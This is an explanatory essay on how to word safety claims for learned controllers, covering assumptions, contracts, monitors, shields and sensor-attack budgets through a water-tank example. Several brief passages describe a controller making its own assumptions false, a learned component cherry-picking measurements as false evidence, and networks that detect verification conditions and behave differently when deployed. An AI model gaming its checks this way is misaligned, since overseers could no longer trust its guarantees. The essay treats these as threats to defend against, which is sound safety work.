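# How to state safety claims about learned controllers that others, or the system itself, can interfere with

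## What a safety claim about a learned controller says

A safety claim about a controller is a statement that the machine it controls will stay out of dangerous conditions. A controller is a device or program that determines from measurements what the machine does next, such as a thermostat, an autopilot, or the program that sets the rate of an infusion pump. Engineers call whatever the controller acts on the plant, so the heated room, the aircraft and the patient's bloodstream are all plants. The controller and plant form a loop in which the controller takes in a measurement of the plant's state and chooses an action, the action changes the state, and the next measurement reflects the change.

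Most safety claims about learned controllers have a guarantee and some assumptions. The guarantee is what will hold, such as "the water stays at or below 10 metres". An assumption is a condition the guarantee depends on, such as "the level gauge is never wrong by more than a metre". Many claims also have an exception clause, such as "unless the sensors are tampered with", which withdraws the claim in certain circumstances. An exception clause is definite if it lists its exceptions and indefinite if it only has a phrase like "unless something interferes". Exceptions can often be rewritten as assumptions, and vice versa, since "unless someone tampers with the gauge" means the same as "if nobody tampers with the gauge".

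A system can obey a safety rule now and still be certain to break it later. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but braking cannot prevent a crash. The paper therefore uses the term "safe set" only for states from which the system, with its actual controller and physical limits, will obey the rule at all later times. A different controller gives a different safe set, so nobody can work out the set from the plant alone.

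Guarantees also differ in strength. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, distinguish hard constraints, which hold at every step, from probabilistic constraints, which hold with at least a stated probability, and soft constraints, which the design only encourages. They add that any guarantee can come only from the assumptions and structure in the problem statement.

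### Why learned controllers raise the question sharply

An engineer can often read a conventional controller's rule in its code, such as "Run the pump at full rate when the gauge shows 8 metres or more". A learned controller is a control policy produced by training, usually a neural network, and its behaviour depends on many numerical weights that no person wrote. Anyone making a claim about it has to run it and observe what it does, or prove something about it mathematically.

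Trial runs cover only the situations that somebody tried. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on proof tools for learned controllers, starts from the premise that testing alone cannot provide the guarantees that safety-critical uses need. But for the largest controllers, testing still provides most of the available evidence. According to *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026), a survey of large pretrained models that run physical machines, failure analysis depends heavily on trials because the models are too opaque for formal inspection.

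To prove a property of a network, a verification tool turns the network's arithmetic into a set of constraints and searches a whole region of inputs for one that breaks the property. If the tool can rule out every such input, the property holds throughout the region, including at inputs nobody tried. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026) note in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* that exact methods struggle with large state spaces and deeper networks. The proof also concerns a mathematical description of the system. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), this description includes the possible starting states, the equations of motion, the admissible perturbations, the network, the unsafe states at each step and the number of steps. The network there takes the state itself as its input, whereas a physical controller would have only a sensor's estimate of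 it.

### A tank, a pump and a network

A water tank illustrates all the parts of a safety claim. The water level starts at or below 8 m and must stay at or below 10 m. Only two things change the level: inflow, which adds at most 1 m per time step, and a pump, which can remove up to 1 m per step. A neural network sets the pump from the reading of a gauge, which is wrong by at most e metres in either direction. The designers have verified that the network pumps at full rate whenever the reading is 8 m or more, but have left open what it does at lower readings.

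So the level always stays below 9 + e metres. It starts at 8, which is less than 9 + e. Now take any step at which the level is still below 9 + e.

- If the gauge reads 8 m or more, the pump removes 1 m and the inflow adds at most 1 m. The level does not rise, so it stays below 9 + e.
- If the gauge reads less than 8 m, the true level is below 8 + e, because the gauge is off by at most e. Even with the pump idle, one step adds at most 1 m, so the next level is below 9 + e.

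These cases cover every step, so if the bound holds at one step, it holds at all later steps. If e is at most 1, the level stays below 10 m and the claim holds.

The proof requires very little of the network. Below 8 m, the network may run the pump, leave it off or switch it on and off without affecting the proof. The starting level could also be anything below 9 + e. The requirement on the gauge's accuracy has no such slack. If e is 2, the tank can stand at 9.9 m while the gauge shows 7.9. The network may then leave the pump off, as its verified property allows, and the next metre of inflow brings the water to 10.9 m.

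A recent medical case has nearly the same structure, with the dose as the inflow and the body's clearance of the drug as the drainage. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) verifies a small network that chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high concentrations. It first uses an automated solver on the network alone to check that, at any permitted concentration, the chosen dose will not push the concentration past the limit, even at that dose's peak effect. It then extends this guarantee to any number of doses with a proof by induction in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The induction works because each dose comes after the previous one has peaked, so the older drug is only declining, and a dose that is safe when given stays safe afterwards. Tools that compute the reachable states step by step cannot cover an unlimited number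 of doses, because their approximation errors accumulate.

The proof establishes less than "the patient will not be overdosed". It models the body as one well-mixed volume and covers only patients who are between 18 and 89 years old and weigh between 50 and 100 kg. The network receives the exact concentration, so the theorem has no counterpart to e. The total in the theorem includes only the doses given, so any drug already in the blood affects the first dose but is not counted in the total. Sirman and colleagues note that a bug in the solver, or in the translation between the two tools, could invalidate the result. The proof is still among the more complete of its kind, but a reader needs these conditions to know what it shows.

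### The model and the machine

Both proofs are about equations, and the people who live below the tank care about water. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, a survey of how engineering papers state their assumptions, give the most useful account of the step between the two. A guarantee about a model, together with the data and other materials used at design time, they call abstract. A guarantee about the physical system in its environment they call operational. An assumption connects the model to the physical system, and they put the relation in one line:

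model guarantee ∧ assumption ⇒ real-world guarantee

Here ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies". For the tank, the model guarantee is the theorem above. The assumption combines five conditions: the real inflow never exceeds 1 m per step, the real pump removes a full metre when commanded to, the real gauge errs by at most 1 m, the water started at or below 8 m, and the program in the control box computes the same function as the network that the designers verified. The gauge's error bound is stipulated in the model, but somebody has to check that the real gauge meets it. If any of the five conditions is false, the tank may overflow even though the theorem is still correct.

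Li and colleagues require that an assumption be both falsifiable and satisfiable, meaning that it could turn out to be false or true. They left "the environment behaves reasonably" out of their data because nobody could say what would violate it.

The last item in the bundle, that the deployed program is the verified network, may not hold in practice. *TorchLean* (2026) points out that verifiers usually work on an exported or recompiled copy of a network, so a proof can concern one object while the deployed system runs another. Even if the copy is faithful, the deployed network can give different results, because computers round their numbers and the order of operations affects the rounding. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the sum 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, which comes to 0 in standard double precision if the machine works from left to right and rounds down,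 and to 1 if it does the subtraction first. The same paper describes networks built to detect such features of their hardware and software and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier tested failed to bound what these networks did once deployed. An honest developer is unlikely to produce such a network by accident, but a dishonest supplier could build one deliberately, and the proof would look the same in either case.

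Hobbs and colleagues distinguish verification, which checks a system against its requirements, from model validation, which evaluates how well a model represents reality. The induction on the water level is verification, while validating the tank model requires measurements with a measuring rod and a flow meter.

### When the "if" part is false

The formula has the form "if A, then B", and in mathematics that form has a precise and slightly odd meaning, the material conditional. It is false in exactly one situation, when A is true and B is false. In all others it is true. Applied to the tank on a particular day, this gives:

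| Gauge error at most 1 m? | Level at or below 10 m? | "If the error is at most 1 m, the level is at or below 10 m" |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | true |
| yes | no | false |
| no | yes | true |
| no | no | true |

In the bottom row, the gauge has failed and the tank has overflowed, but the claim is still true. It covers only days when the gauge works, so a day with a failed gauge cannot refute it. Logicians call a conditional vacuously true when it is true only because its "if" part is false.

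Philosophers have long disputed whether the everyday "if" works this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) gives the example of someone who hears "if you touch that wire, you will get an electric shock" and leaves the wire alone. On the material reading, the remark is true whether the wire is live or dead. Many philosophers reject that reading, and on one rival account the remark is true only if touching the wire would have caused a shock. The same entry includes David Lewis's example of a speaker who says of some wholesome mushrooms, "you won't eat those and live". The listener trusts the speaker and doesn't eat them, so the sentence is true even though it misled the listener. A safety claim can mislead in the same way if its reader assumes the "if" part holds and its author knows it doesn't.

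The theorem about the tank can be vacuous as a whole or only for a particular run. It covers every possible run of the model and rules out those in which the gauge is good and the tank overflows. The theorem as a whole would be vacuous only if no run could satisfy its assumptions, for instance because they contradict each other. Requiring satisfiable assumptions prevents this, but the theorem still doesn't rule out an overflow on a day when the gauge breaks.

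Hardware designers encounter vacuously true claims often enough that they have written tools to detect them. A standard example is the requirement that a circuit acknowledge every request, which a circuit satisfies vacuously if it never produces a request. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) quotes a report by Beer and colleagues that typically 20% of specifications pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. In Beer and colleagues' experience, a vacuous pass always pointed to a real fault in the design, the specification or the description of the environment.

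### How assumptions fail, and five views on the wording

On 14 December 2005, the 1.5-billion-gallon upper reservoir of the Taum Sauk hydroelectric plant in Missouri overfilled and collapsed. Rogers and Watkins, of the Missouri University of Science & Technology, attribute the disaster to design and construction flaws, instrument error and human error, including sensors that malfunctioned or were badly placed or programmed. The Southeast Missourian's *AmerenUE was told reservoir might fail* quotes an e-mail from that October in which an employee wrote that a bend in the gauge pipes made the level look lower than it was. In the terms of the tank example, e had grown and the people in charge had been told in writing. As a backup, a set of probes was meant to shut the plant down if water touched them. According to St. Louis Public Radio's *Ameren moved sensors on Taum Sauk reservoir* (2007),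 investigators found that employees had raised the probes so high that the water never touched them.

This example shows two ways an assumption can fail, even without a neural network or an attacker. A pipe can bend by chance, through wear, weather or poor fastening. A person can also cause the failure, whether a technician who moves the probe because he is tired of false alarms or a saboteur who feeds the gauge false readings. A learned controller can also make the assumption false through its own actions, as when a certain rhythm of pumping raises waves that throw the gauge off by more than e. Interference is any act, by an outside actor or by the system itself, that makes an assumption false or stops the controller from working as described. The act need not be deliberate, but a pipe that bends by chance does not count. The distinction between interference and chance matters for evidence,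 because years of maintenance records may show how often gauges drift but very little about what a person or an optimised policy will do to one.

Engineers, logicians and security researchers have drawn different lessons from this for the wording of a claim, and five views stand out:

- A claim should list every assumption on which it rests, so that others can check each one.
- A claim should state an interference budget, meaning the amount of interference under which the guarantee still holds, such as one corrupted sensor in three.
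- A claim is acceptable only if its authors have made sure that the controller cannot satisfy it by breaking its own assumptions.
- An open-ended exception such as "unless something interferes" can still be informative, even when nobody is able to list the exceptions in advance.
- Conditional claims, however carefully worded, say little once someone is attacking, because the attacker can go straight for the "if" part.

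## The view that every assumption should be listed

Engineers who hold this view usually write a safety claim as an assume-guarantee contract, a pair (A, G) in which A is the assumptions and G is the guarantee. The format comes from software engineering, where it records the conditions a module's inputs must meet and what the module will deliver if they do. A contract guarantees nothing when A is false. Its defenders accept this because every claim about a physical machine has limits, and a contract lets a buyer or an inspector read them before anything goes wrong.

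Contracts also save work. In *Verifying Contracts for Perturbed Control Systems using Linear Programming*, Sharf, Besselink and Johansson (2021) point out that engineers who verify a control system as a single block have to start again after even a tiny change, such as swapping one actuator (a part that carries out the controller's commands) for a comparable one. If each part has its own contract, engineers only have to check the new actuator against the old one's contract.

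### Contracts for a tank and a gate

Sharf and colleagues define satisfaction as follows. A system satisfies (A, G) if, for every input that A allows and every output the system could produce from it, the input and output together meet G. An input here is a whole history, such as the inflow at every step. The contract for the water tank is:

- A: the tank's five conditions, on the inflow, the gauge, the pump, the starting level and the program in the control box.
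- G: the level stays below 10 m.

In *Behavioural assume-guarantee contracts for linear dynamical systems*, Shali, van der Schaft and Besselink (2021) call an environment compatible with a contract if its behaviour stays within the assumptions A. A system has to work in every compatible environment, but they prove that engineers need to check only the most permissive one, in which anything that A allows can happen. They also note that a system cannot restrict its own inputs. A pump controller cannot guarantee that a river stays low, so any limit on the inflow has to appear in A.

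Some contracts are better than others, and the technical term for this is refinement. One contract refines another if it has the same or weaker assumptions and, wherever the other's assumptions hold, a guarantee at least as strong. If A and G stand for sets of histories, contract 1 refines contract 2 when

A₂ ⊆ A₁ and G₁ ∩ A₂ ⊆ G₂.

The tank's proof has slack in the starting level, so a contract that replaces "starts at or below 8 m" with "starts below 10 m" refines the one above. A contract that requires a gauge accurate to 0.5 m and guarantees a level below 9.5 m is not comparable with it, because both its assumptions and its guarantee are stronger. Neither contract gives a figure for the level when the gauge error exceeds its limit, which is one reason some engineers prefer an interference budget.

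The definition can rank a contract that no system could implement above one that a system could. Shali and colleagues call a contract consistent if at least one system could implement it. An inconsistent contract has no implementations, so it is vacuously true that all of them also implement any other contract. If its assumptions were weak enough, a supplier's guarantee that the tank would be full and empty at once could outrank a competitor's achievable one. Buyers should check that contracts are consistent before comparing them.

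Now suppose the water enters through a gate upstream, with its own contract:

- A: the river stands at most 3 m above the gate's sill, and a mechanical stop limits how far the gate opens.
- G: the gate lets in at most 0.9 m of water per step, measured as a rise in the tank.

Discharging an assumption means proving it from something else instead of taking it on trust. The gate's guarantee discharges most of the tank's inflow assumption. The tank can accept 1 m from all sources and the gate supplies at most 0.9 m, so the engineer still has to assume that rain and runoff add no more than 0.1 m. In the combined contract, assumptions about the river's height, the mechanical stop, and rain and runoff replace the assumption about total inflow.

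Two components can even rely on each other. Suppose the gate's motor gets wet and fails if the tank reaches 10 m. The gate's contract then assumes a level below 10 m, while the tank's contract assumes a limited inflow. The argument still works if it proceeds one time step at a time. The tank starts at 8 m, so the motor is dry and the gate works during the first step. This limits the inflow and keeps the level below 10 m, so the motor is still dry for the second step, and so on. If each guarantee depended on the other at the same instant, both could fail together without a breach of either contract.

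The environment can also include people. *Assuring Safety under Uncertainty in Learning-Based Control Systems* (Cheng, 2021) proposes contracts that give surrounding agents, such as other drivers, loose responsibilities learned from data, instead of treating their behavior as purely random. The drivers have not agreed to these responsibilities, so they are only assumptions about how the drivers will behave.

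### Checking an assumption while the system runs

Once an assumption is explicit, engineers can build a device to monitor it, such as a second gauge for the tank. If the two gauges differ by more than 2 m, at least one is off by more than 1 m, and the controller can respond by running the pump at full rate. This fallback works whatever the gauges show, as long as the inflow is within its limit. But agreement between the gauges proves much less than disagreement, because both could be wrong in the same direction.

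In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) built a more elaborate version for a quadrotor (a small four-rotor helicopter) that learned to fly up and down in a room. Their method has five steps.

1. The designers write down the equations of motion with one unknown term d(x), a disturbance that represents every force the model leaves out. It depends on the state x, here the altitude and vertical speed. They choose a range D(x) that should contain it.
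2. A computer solves a game in which the controller tries to avoid the floor and ceiling while an imaginary opponent picks the worst disturbance within D(x). The solution gives each state a number V(x), the smallest margin from failure that the controller can still secure, and a best safe action. The safe set consists of the states where V(x) is zero or more.
3. In flight, the learned controller may do anything while V(x) is above zero. At the edge of the safe set, the safe action replaces its choice.
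4. The system estimates the disturbance by comparing its measured motion with the model's prediction. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates an unknown function together with a margin of error at each point, turns these estimates into a new range D(x). The computer then solves the game again, which can take seconds or minutes.
5. Between these updates, the system keeps calculating λ(x), the probability that the disturbance at its present state lies within D(x), given all the measurements so far. If λ(x) falls to a threshold λ₀, the safe action takes over, even far from the edge.

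The learned controller therefore acts only while V(x) > 0 and λ(x) > λ₀.

Earlier guarantees of this type required D(x) to be right throughout the permitted region. Fisac and colleagues prove that it only has to be right along one contour of V that encloses the current state and lies within the safe set. The system must cross this contour to leave the region inside it, and the safe action works at the contour. This result refines the earlier ones because it gives the same guarantee under a weaker assumption. The result was hard to use in flight, though, because the numerical methods of the time could estimate the joint probability for only about 25 points. The quadrotor instead used λ(x), which concerns only its present state and does not guarantee safety overall.

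In one flight, the learned controller began with all its weights at zero and let the quadrotor fall. The safety controller caught it with full thrust near the floor, and within about a minute the learned controller was roughly following its target altitude. In another flight, which tested the updates, the system computed a safe set from 10 seconds of data, but the set was too large. The measured disturbances soon approached the limits of D(x), confidence fell, and the safety controller kept the quadrotor away from the ground until a better estimate was ready.

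The last experiment deliberately violated an assumption. The designers fixed D(x) at plus or minus 2 m/s², then switched on a fan aimed at the quadrotor about 45 seconds into the flight. Without the confidence check, the quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly. With the check, it detected the mismatch and avoided the disturbed air for the rest of the flight.

The result is encouraging, but the theorem does not explain it, because the theory treats the disturbance as a fixed function of altitude and vertical speed, and the fan changed that function partway through. Fisac and colleagues describe the local check as best-effort. The check also assumed that the motion-capture system supplying the quadrotor's state was accurate, and bad position data would have corrupted both the check and the flight. Unlike the tank's retreat, the quadrotor's safe action came from the same model that the measurements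 had just cast doubt on.

False alarms are another drawback. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021) describes a successor method that updates the old safe set instead of computing each new one from scratch. In its simulations, noise in the disturbance measurements sometimes made the safe set shrink even though the disturbance had not changed.

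### Several models instead of one

Fisac's method uses one model with an adjustable error term. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, start with a set of models, any one of which might be right. Each has a machine-checked proof that a certain control rule is safe if the model is accurate. At every step, the learned controller may take only actions that are safe under all the remaining models. The system then drops any model whose predictions are contradicted by what happened. Having fewer models usually gives the controller more freedom, so one version of the method deliberately picks safe actions that will rule models out.

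The safety theorem assumes that the initial set of models contains an accurate one. Observations never contradict the accurate model, so it stays in the set, and every permitted action must be safe under it. Assuming that one model in a set is accurate is weaker than assuming that a particular model is. But a larger set leaves fewer actions that are safe under every model, and the method requires that there always be at least one such action.

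Fulton and Platzer tested the method on simulated cruise control, with an unknown factor that distorted the car's acceleration. Over 1,000 training episodes, it had no safety violations and 204 fewer crashes than an earlier method that relied on a single model. These experiments assumed that the true model was in the set. If it isn't, the system may eventually discard every model. The published algorithm permits any action that is safe under all the remaining models, so when none remain, it permits every action. A practical version needs an explicit rule for this case, such as stopping the car.

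### Shields with movable bounds

A shield is a filter that replaces a learned controller's unsafe actions. A shield based on cautious assumptions can make a machine almost useless, so recent designs loosen the restrictions as evidence comes in. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, provide a language for specifying such shields. A specification has separate sections for assumptions, unknown quantities, bounds on those quantities, and observations that may tighten the bounds.

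One of their examples is a train that must stop before a given point. The controller commands an acceleration u, but the train's actual acceleration is θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. If the strongest braking command is −B, the guaranteed braking rate b is B times the lowest plausible θ, minus the highest plausible φ. A train at speed v then needs a stopping distance of v²/(2b). At 20 m/s, that distance is 400 m if the guaranteed rate is 0.5 m/s². If measurements raise the guaranteed rate to 0.8 m/s², the distance falls to 250 m, and the shield can let the train get closer to the point before braking.

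Each statistical estimate could be wrong, so the shield has a total allowed probability of failure, typically around one in a million. Every new bound uses up part of it. Feng and colleagues also forbid the learned part of the system to select observations by their values. Otherwise it could measure the brakes many times, keep only the best result and use it as false evidence that they were excellent. For the same reason, the shield may not reuse an observation in a later control cycle.

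The bounds on θ and φ can only tighten, which is reasonable if the brakes never change. If rain makes the rails slippery, an earlier bound may become false, but the shield will keep using it. Feng and colleagues handle variation along the track more carefully. In an example with unknown slopes, a bound measured at one place loosens as the train moves away, at a rate that depends on an assumed limit on how quickly the slope can change.

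The one-in-a-million figure also deserves some suspicion. It depends on the extreme end of an assumed distribution for the measurement noise, where there is little data to check the assumption. Cheng found that widely used uncertainty models can be highly inaccurate when they predict rare events.

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, let the shield learn from experience how the machine moves. Before allowing an action, the shield estimates the probability that a simple backup controller could then return the machine to a region that the backup never leaves. If that probability is too low, the backup takes over at once. Their main theorem requires that the backup does in fact keep the machine in that region, that the region is safe and the machine starts in it, and that the failure probabilities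 allowed at each step add up to the allowed total. A total of 1% split equally over 1,000 steps allows a failure probability of one in 100,000 per step.

Someone who wants every assumption listed would add to the theorem the ones that the paper relies on elsewhere: smooth dynamics, disturbances with a known bound, sensor noise of known size and a well-calibrated model of the motion. The condition on the backup controller is also demanding, because somebody must already know a region that the controller will never leave, even though the method is for machines with unknown dynamics.

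### Specifications, requirements and signatures

Some assumptions are beyond any monitor. In the 1990s the software researchers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave separated two statements that engineers often run together. A requirement describes what people want in the world, such as "no water comes over the wall". A specification describes what the machine must do at its interface with the world, such as "command full pumping whenever the reading is 8 m or more". A machine can meet a specification because it concerns only signals that the machine receives or sends. It can't meet the requirement alone. Domain knowledge, meaning facts about the gauge, the pump and the river, has to fill the gap:

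domain knowledge, specification ⊢ requirement

The symbol ⊢ means that the right-hand side follows from the left. The separation shows that the network's developer can vouch for the specification, but someone who knows the site has to vouch for the gauge.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) turns this into a procedure for AI agents, programs that act for people by using tools such as payment and booking services. In its example, a travel agency's agent arranges a family's trip under a formal contract with a 2,000-euro budget. Before each tool call, the agent must supply a proof that the call keeps to the contract, and a separate program runs the call only if the proof is correct. The guarantee holds even if the agent is malicious, but it depends on the proof checker, the software that isolates the agent, and the descriptions of what each tool does. If the description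 of the booking tool omitted a fee, the family could go over budget even if every proof were correct. The parties therefore review the evidence for these descriptions when they sign, and record each remaining assumption along with who accepts responsibility for it.

The same record for the tank might look like this:

| Assumption | Evidence | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| River at most 3 m above the sill | flood records, river gauge | river authority |
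| Gate lets in at most 0.9 m per step | the gate's contract | gate manufacturer |
| Rain and runoff add at most 0.1 m per step | weather records | site operator |
| Gauge errs by at most 1 m | second gauge, monthly inspection | maintenance contractor |
| Pump removes 1 m per step on command | regular test runs | pump supplier |
| Water starts at or below 8 m | measuring rod on the day of start-up | site operator |
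| Control box runs the verified network | comparison of the installed program with the verified one | controller's developer |

The table is more useful than the contract alone because an empty cell in the last column shows a condition that everyone is relying on but nobody has accepted responsibility for.

### Can a list be complete?

A contract needs an entry for each fact that the proof uses, and a proof has a finite number of premises. If a necessary premise is missing, a sound proof checker will reject the proof. The usual objection to listing every assumption is that nobody can foresee everything that might go wrong. This is true, but the contract doesn't need an entry for each possible cause. For example, "The gauge errs by at most 1 m" covers bent pipes, ice, spiders and sabotage, as well as causes the designer never thought of.

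The objection is stronger when applied to the model itself. A designer who forgets that rain falls into the tank can write a valid proof about a tank without rain, and a proof checker cannot detect the omission. Critics can also argue that each assumption added to the list has conditions of its own, which would then need listing too. Defenders of open-ended exceptions take this regress seriously.

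Supporters of contracts reply that people can find and correct an omission from a definite list. Suppose the tank overflows and investigators establish that every listed assumption held. The claim is then false, and either the proof has an error or the list is missing an assumption. If the investigators find that rain caused the overflow, they can add an assumption about rain to the next tank's contract. If the claim had included the exception "unless something interferes", its author could have cited the overflow itself as proof of interference, and nobody would have had to change anything.

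The reply is convincing, but it works better for some systems than for others. A manufacturer with thousands of small pumps will learn about missing assumptions from minor faults and near misses, but the owner of a single large reservoir may learn about one only when the wall fails. A supplier also has a reason to make the list too long, because every added assumption makes the claim harder to refute. Refinement gives buyers some protection, since a contract with more assumptions and the same guarantee is a worse contract, but buyers have to compare the lists to find out which contract is worse.

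## The view that a claim should say how much interference it survives

The water tank's contract guarantees nothing once the gauge error exceeds 1 m, whether the error is 1.1 m or 5 m. Engineers who prefer interference budgets think this leaves out information that the designers often have. They would replace "if nobody interferes" with a limit, such as "if nobody corrupts more than one gauge in three". This assumption is weaker than the assumption that every gauge is sound, so a contract that uses it and keeps the same guarantee refines the old one.

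### How many sensors can go wrong

Designers of robust controllers usually assume a limit on the size of any disturbance. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, reject that assumption for attacks, because someone who controls a sensor can make it report any number at all. They limit the number of corrupted sensors instead. Their model has two equations:

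x(t+1) = A x(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + e(t)

Here x(t) is the state at step t, and the matrix A turns it into the next state. The matrix C turns the state into what the sensors should read, y(t) is what they actually read, and e(t) is what the attacker adds. The entry in e(t) for an uncorrupted sensor is always zero, and the entry for a corrupted one can be anything. The defender does not know which sensors are corrupted, but the set stays the same throughout.

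A system is observable if its readings over several steps are enough to work out its state. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013) states the main result, that a defender can recover the exact state despite any q corrupted sensors if and only if the system stays observable after any 2q sensors are removed. Fawzi and colleagues express the same condition by requiring that any two different starting states produce different readings on more than 2q sensors.

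The factor of two comes from the attacker's ability to imitate another state. Suppose that the true level is 9 m, and that a level of 6 m would give different readings on only two sensors. An attacker who corrupts one of them can make it indicate 6 m while the other still indicates 9 m. The defender cannot calculate which sensor is corrupted, because both explanations fit all the data. If the two levels would give different readings on three sensors, corrupting one leaves two that indicate 9 m, and the level could be 6 m only if both of those were corrupted.

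A tank with three level gauges therefore tolerates one corrupted gauge, because any single gauge is enough to show the level. Four gauges still tolerate only one, because tolerating two would require at least one gauge to remain after four are removed. Five gauges tolerate two. A system with p sensors always tolerates fewer than p/2 corrupted ones, and Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all linear systems tolerate the largest whole number below p/2.

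For the tank, the controller only has to use the middle of the three readings. If two gauges are sound and each is off by at most e, the middle reading either comes from one of them or lies between them, so it is also off by at most e. The proof that the level stays below 9 + e works as before, with the middle reading in place of the single gauge. A controller with only two gauges has to switch to full pumping when they disagree, but a third gauge lets it keep operating normally.

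"Almost all systems" excludes some that engineers might well build. A tank with one level gauge and four flow meters has five sensors, but it tolerates no corruption of the level gauge, because the flow meters show only how fast the level is changing. Calculating the budget of a particular system can also take a lot of computation. The direct method may require checking every subset of the sensors, which means 32 subsets for five sensors and about a trillion for forty. Finding the smallest set of corrupted sensors that explains the readings is also a hard problem in general. *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (2014) uses an automated reasoning tool for that search.

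A claim that relies on the theorem should list the theorem's assumptions. The theorem assumes that the model is linear and has no noise, and that the attacker takes longer to capture a new sensor than the defender takes to estimate the state. Corrupted pumps and valves need a separate condition, which *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (Showkatbakhsh, Shoukry and colleagues, 2019) gives for systems in which the attacker controls some sensors and some actuators.

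Within its assumptions, though, the limit applies to every controller, including learned ones, so better training cannot make up for missing sensors. Fawzi and colleagues show that if any controller can stabilise the system from the corrupted readings, the state can also be recovered from them.

The number of corrupted sensors a controller can tolerate is only meaningful if the sensors can fail separately. At Taum Sauk the pipes that held the gauges bent, and three gauges in one bent pipe would all have read low, so the middle reading would have been wrong too. A supplier who claims that a controller tolerates one corrupted gauge in three should therefore say what the three have in common, such as a mounting, a power supply, a software version or a technician.

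### Claims that weaken gradually

A guarantee that assumes a limit on the number of corrupted sensors no longer applies once that limit is exceeded, while other guarantees weaken gradually as the interference grows. In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) set out four goals for systems that rely on assumptions, and argue that a small violation of the assumptions should lead to only a small violation of the guarantee. They give the example of a flight control system designed for fewer than 100 simultaneous arrivals. When the 101st plane arrives, an automatically constructed controller could stop serving planes altogether and still satisfy its specification.

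The tank's original bound of 9 + e metres already has this property, since a gauge error of 1.2 m instead of 1 m raises the bound by 0.2 m. This was not visible in the contract, which fixed e at 1.

Control theorists call the general version input-to-state safety. In the definition of Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, a function h is zero or more at safe states and negative at the rest, which gives the safe set

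C = {x : h(x) ≥ 0}.

A disturbance d then alters the controller's commands. The definition introduces a larger set,

C_d = {x : h(x) + γ(‖d‖) ≥ 0},

where ‖d‖ is the largest size the disturbance reaches and γ is a function that starts at zero and always increases. The set C is input-to-state safe if, for every disturbance up to some fixed limit, a system that starts in C_d stays in C_d. With no disturbance, the two sets are the same. Engineers had long left a buffer inside the safe limits without a way to calculate how large it should be, and γ gives its size.

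A controller can be safe without disturbances yet place no bound on the state when there is one. In Kolathaya and Ames's example, the state x changes at the rate −x + x²u, where u is the command, and x must stay at or below 2. A controller that always commands zero is safe, because x then shrinks towards zero. But if a constant disturbance of 1 is added to the command when x is 2, the rate becomes −2 + 4 = 2. The state then rises at an increasing rate and passes every bound in less than 0.7 units of time. Their improved controller commands −x², which guarantees that x stays at or below 2 + ‖d‖²/4, where ‖d‖ is the largest size the disturbance reaches. For a disturbance of 1, the limit is 2.25.

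That figure is very cautious. At x = 2 the improved controller pushes the state back down for any disturbance below 4.5, so x never goes above 2, although the formula would allow it to reach about 7. A buyer might therefore pay for a much larger buffer than the machine needs. Kolathaya and Ames also find the definition less interesting for unlimited disturbances, because a large disturbance makes C_d so large that it includes states far into the unsafe zone.

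Extra inflow affects the tank differently from gauge error. Suppose the gauge is exact but the inflow can reach 1.1 m per step instead of 1 m. The pump still removes 1 m per step whenever the level is 8 m or more.

- The step that takes the level across 8 m starts below 8 m, possibly with the pump idle, so it ends below 9.1 m.
- From then on the pump runs at full rate, and each further step raises the level by at most 0.1 m.
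- After nine further steps, the level is still below 10 m. The tenth could take it to just under 10.1 m.

So at least nine steps after the crossing are safe. If the inflow exceeds its limit by δ metres per step, the number of further safe steps is 1/δ rounded down, minus one. An excess of 0.01 m gives 99 steps, and an excess of 0.5 m gives one.

This is useful to an operator who can close a gate within nine steps, but it is not input-to-state safety. The pump has no spare capacity, so a constant excess of even a millimetre raises the level forever, and no larger set can contain it unless the pump is made stronger.

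A system's ability to recover from interference also matters. Bloem and colleagues describe k-resilience, which Ehlers and Topcu adapted for constructing controllers automatically. A k-resilient system keeps its guarantees if at most k violations of the assumptions occur between violation-free periods that are long enough for the system to recover. The tank as built never has to recover, because an inflow of exactly 1 m is within the assumption and holds the water level steady.

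Suppose the tank now has a pump that removes 1.1 m per step, and a violation is a step with an inflow between 1 m and 1.2 m. If the level starts below 9 m, the worst first violation carries the water across 8 m with the pump idle and leaves it below 9.2 m. Each later violation adds at most 0.1 m, so the level is still below 10 m after nine violations. Each step without a violation then lowers the level by at least 0.1 m while the pump runs at full rate, so ten such steps bring it back below 9 m. The tank is therefore 9-resilient with a recovery period of ten steps. The claim must still state the 1.2 m limit, because a limit on the number of violations does not rule out a single step that brings in 3 m.

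Experimenters have to measure recovery in learned robot controllers. In *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026), Jo and colleagues injected faults into a robot's joints for different lengths of time and then removed them. The longer the fault had lasted, the less often the robot recovered. A k-resilience claim for such a robot would need a limit on how long each violation lasts and evidence that the robot recovers from a violation of that length.

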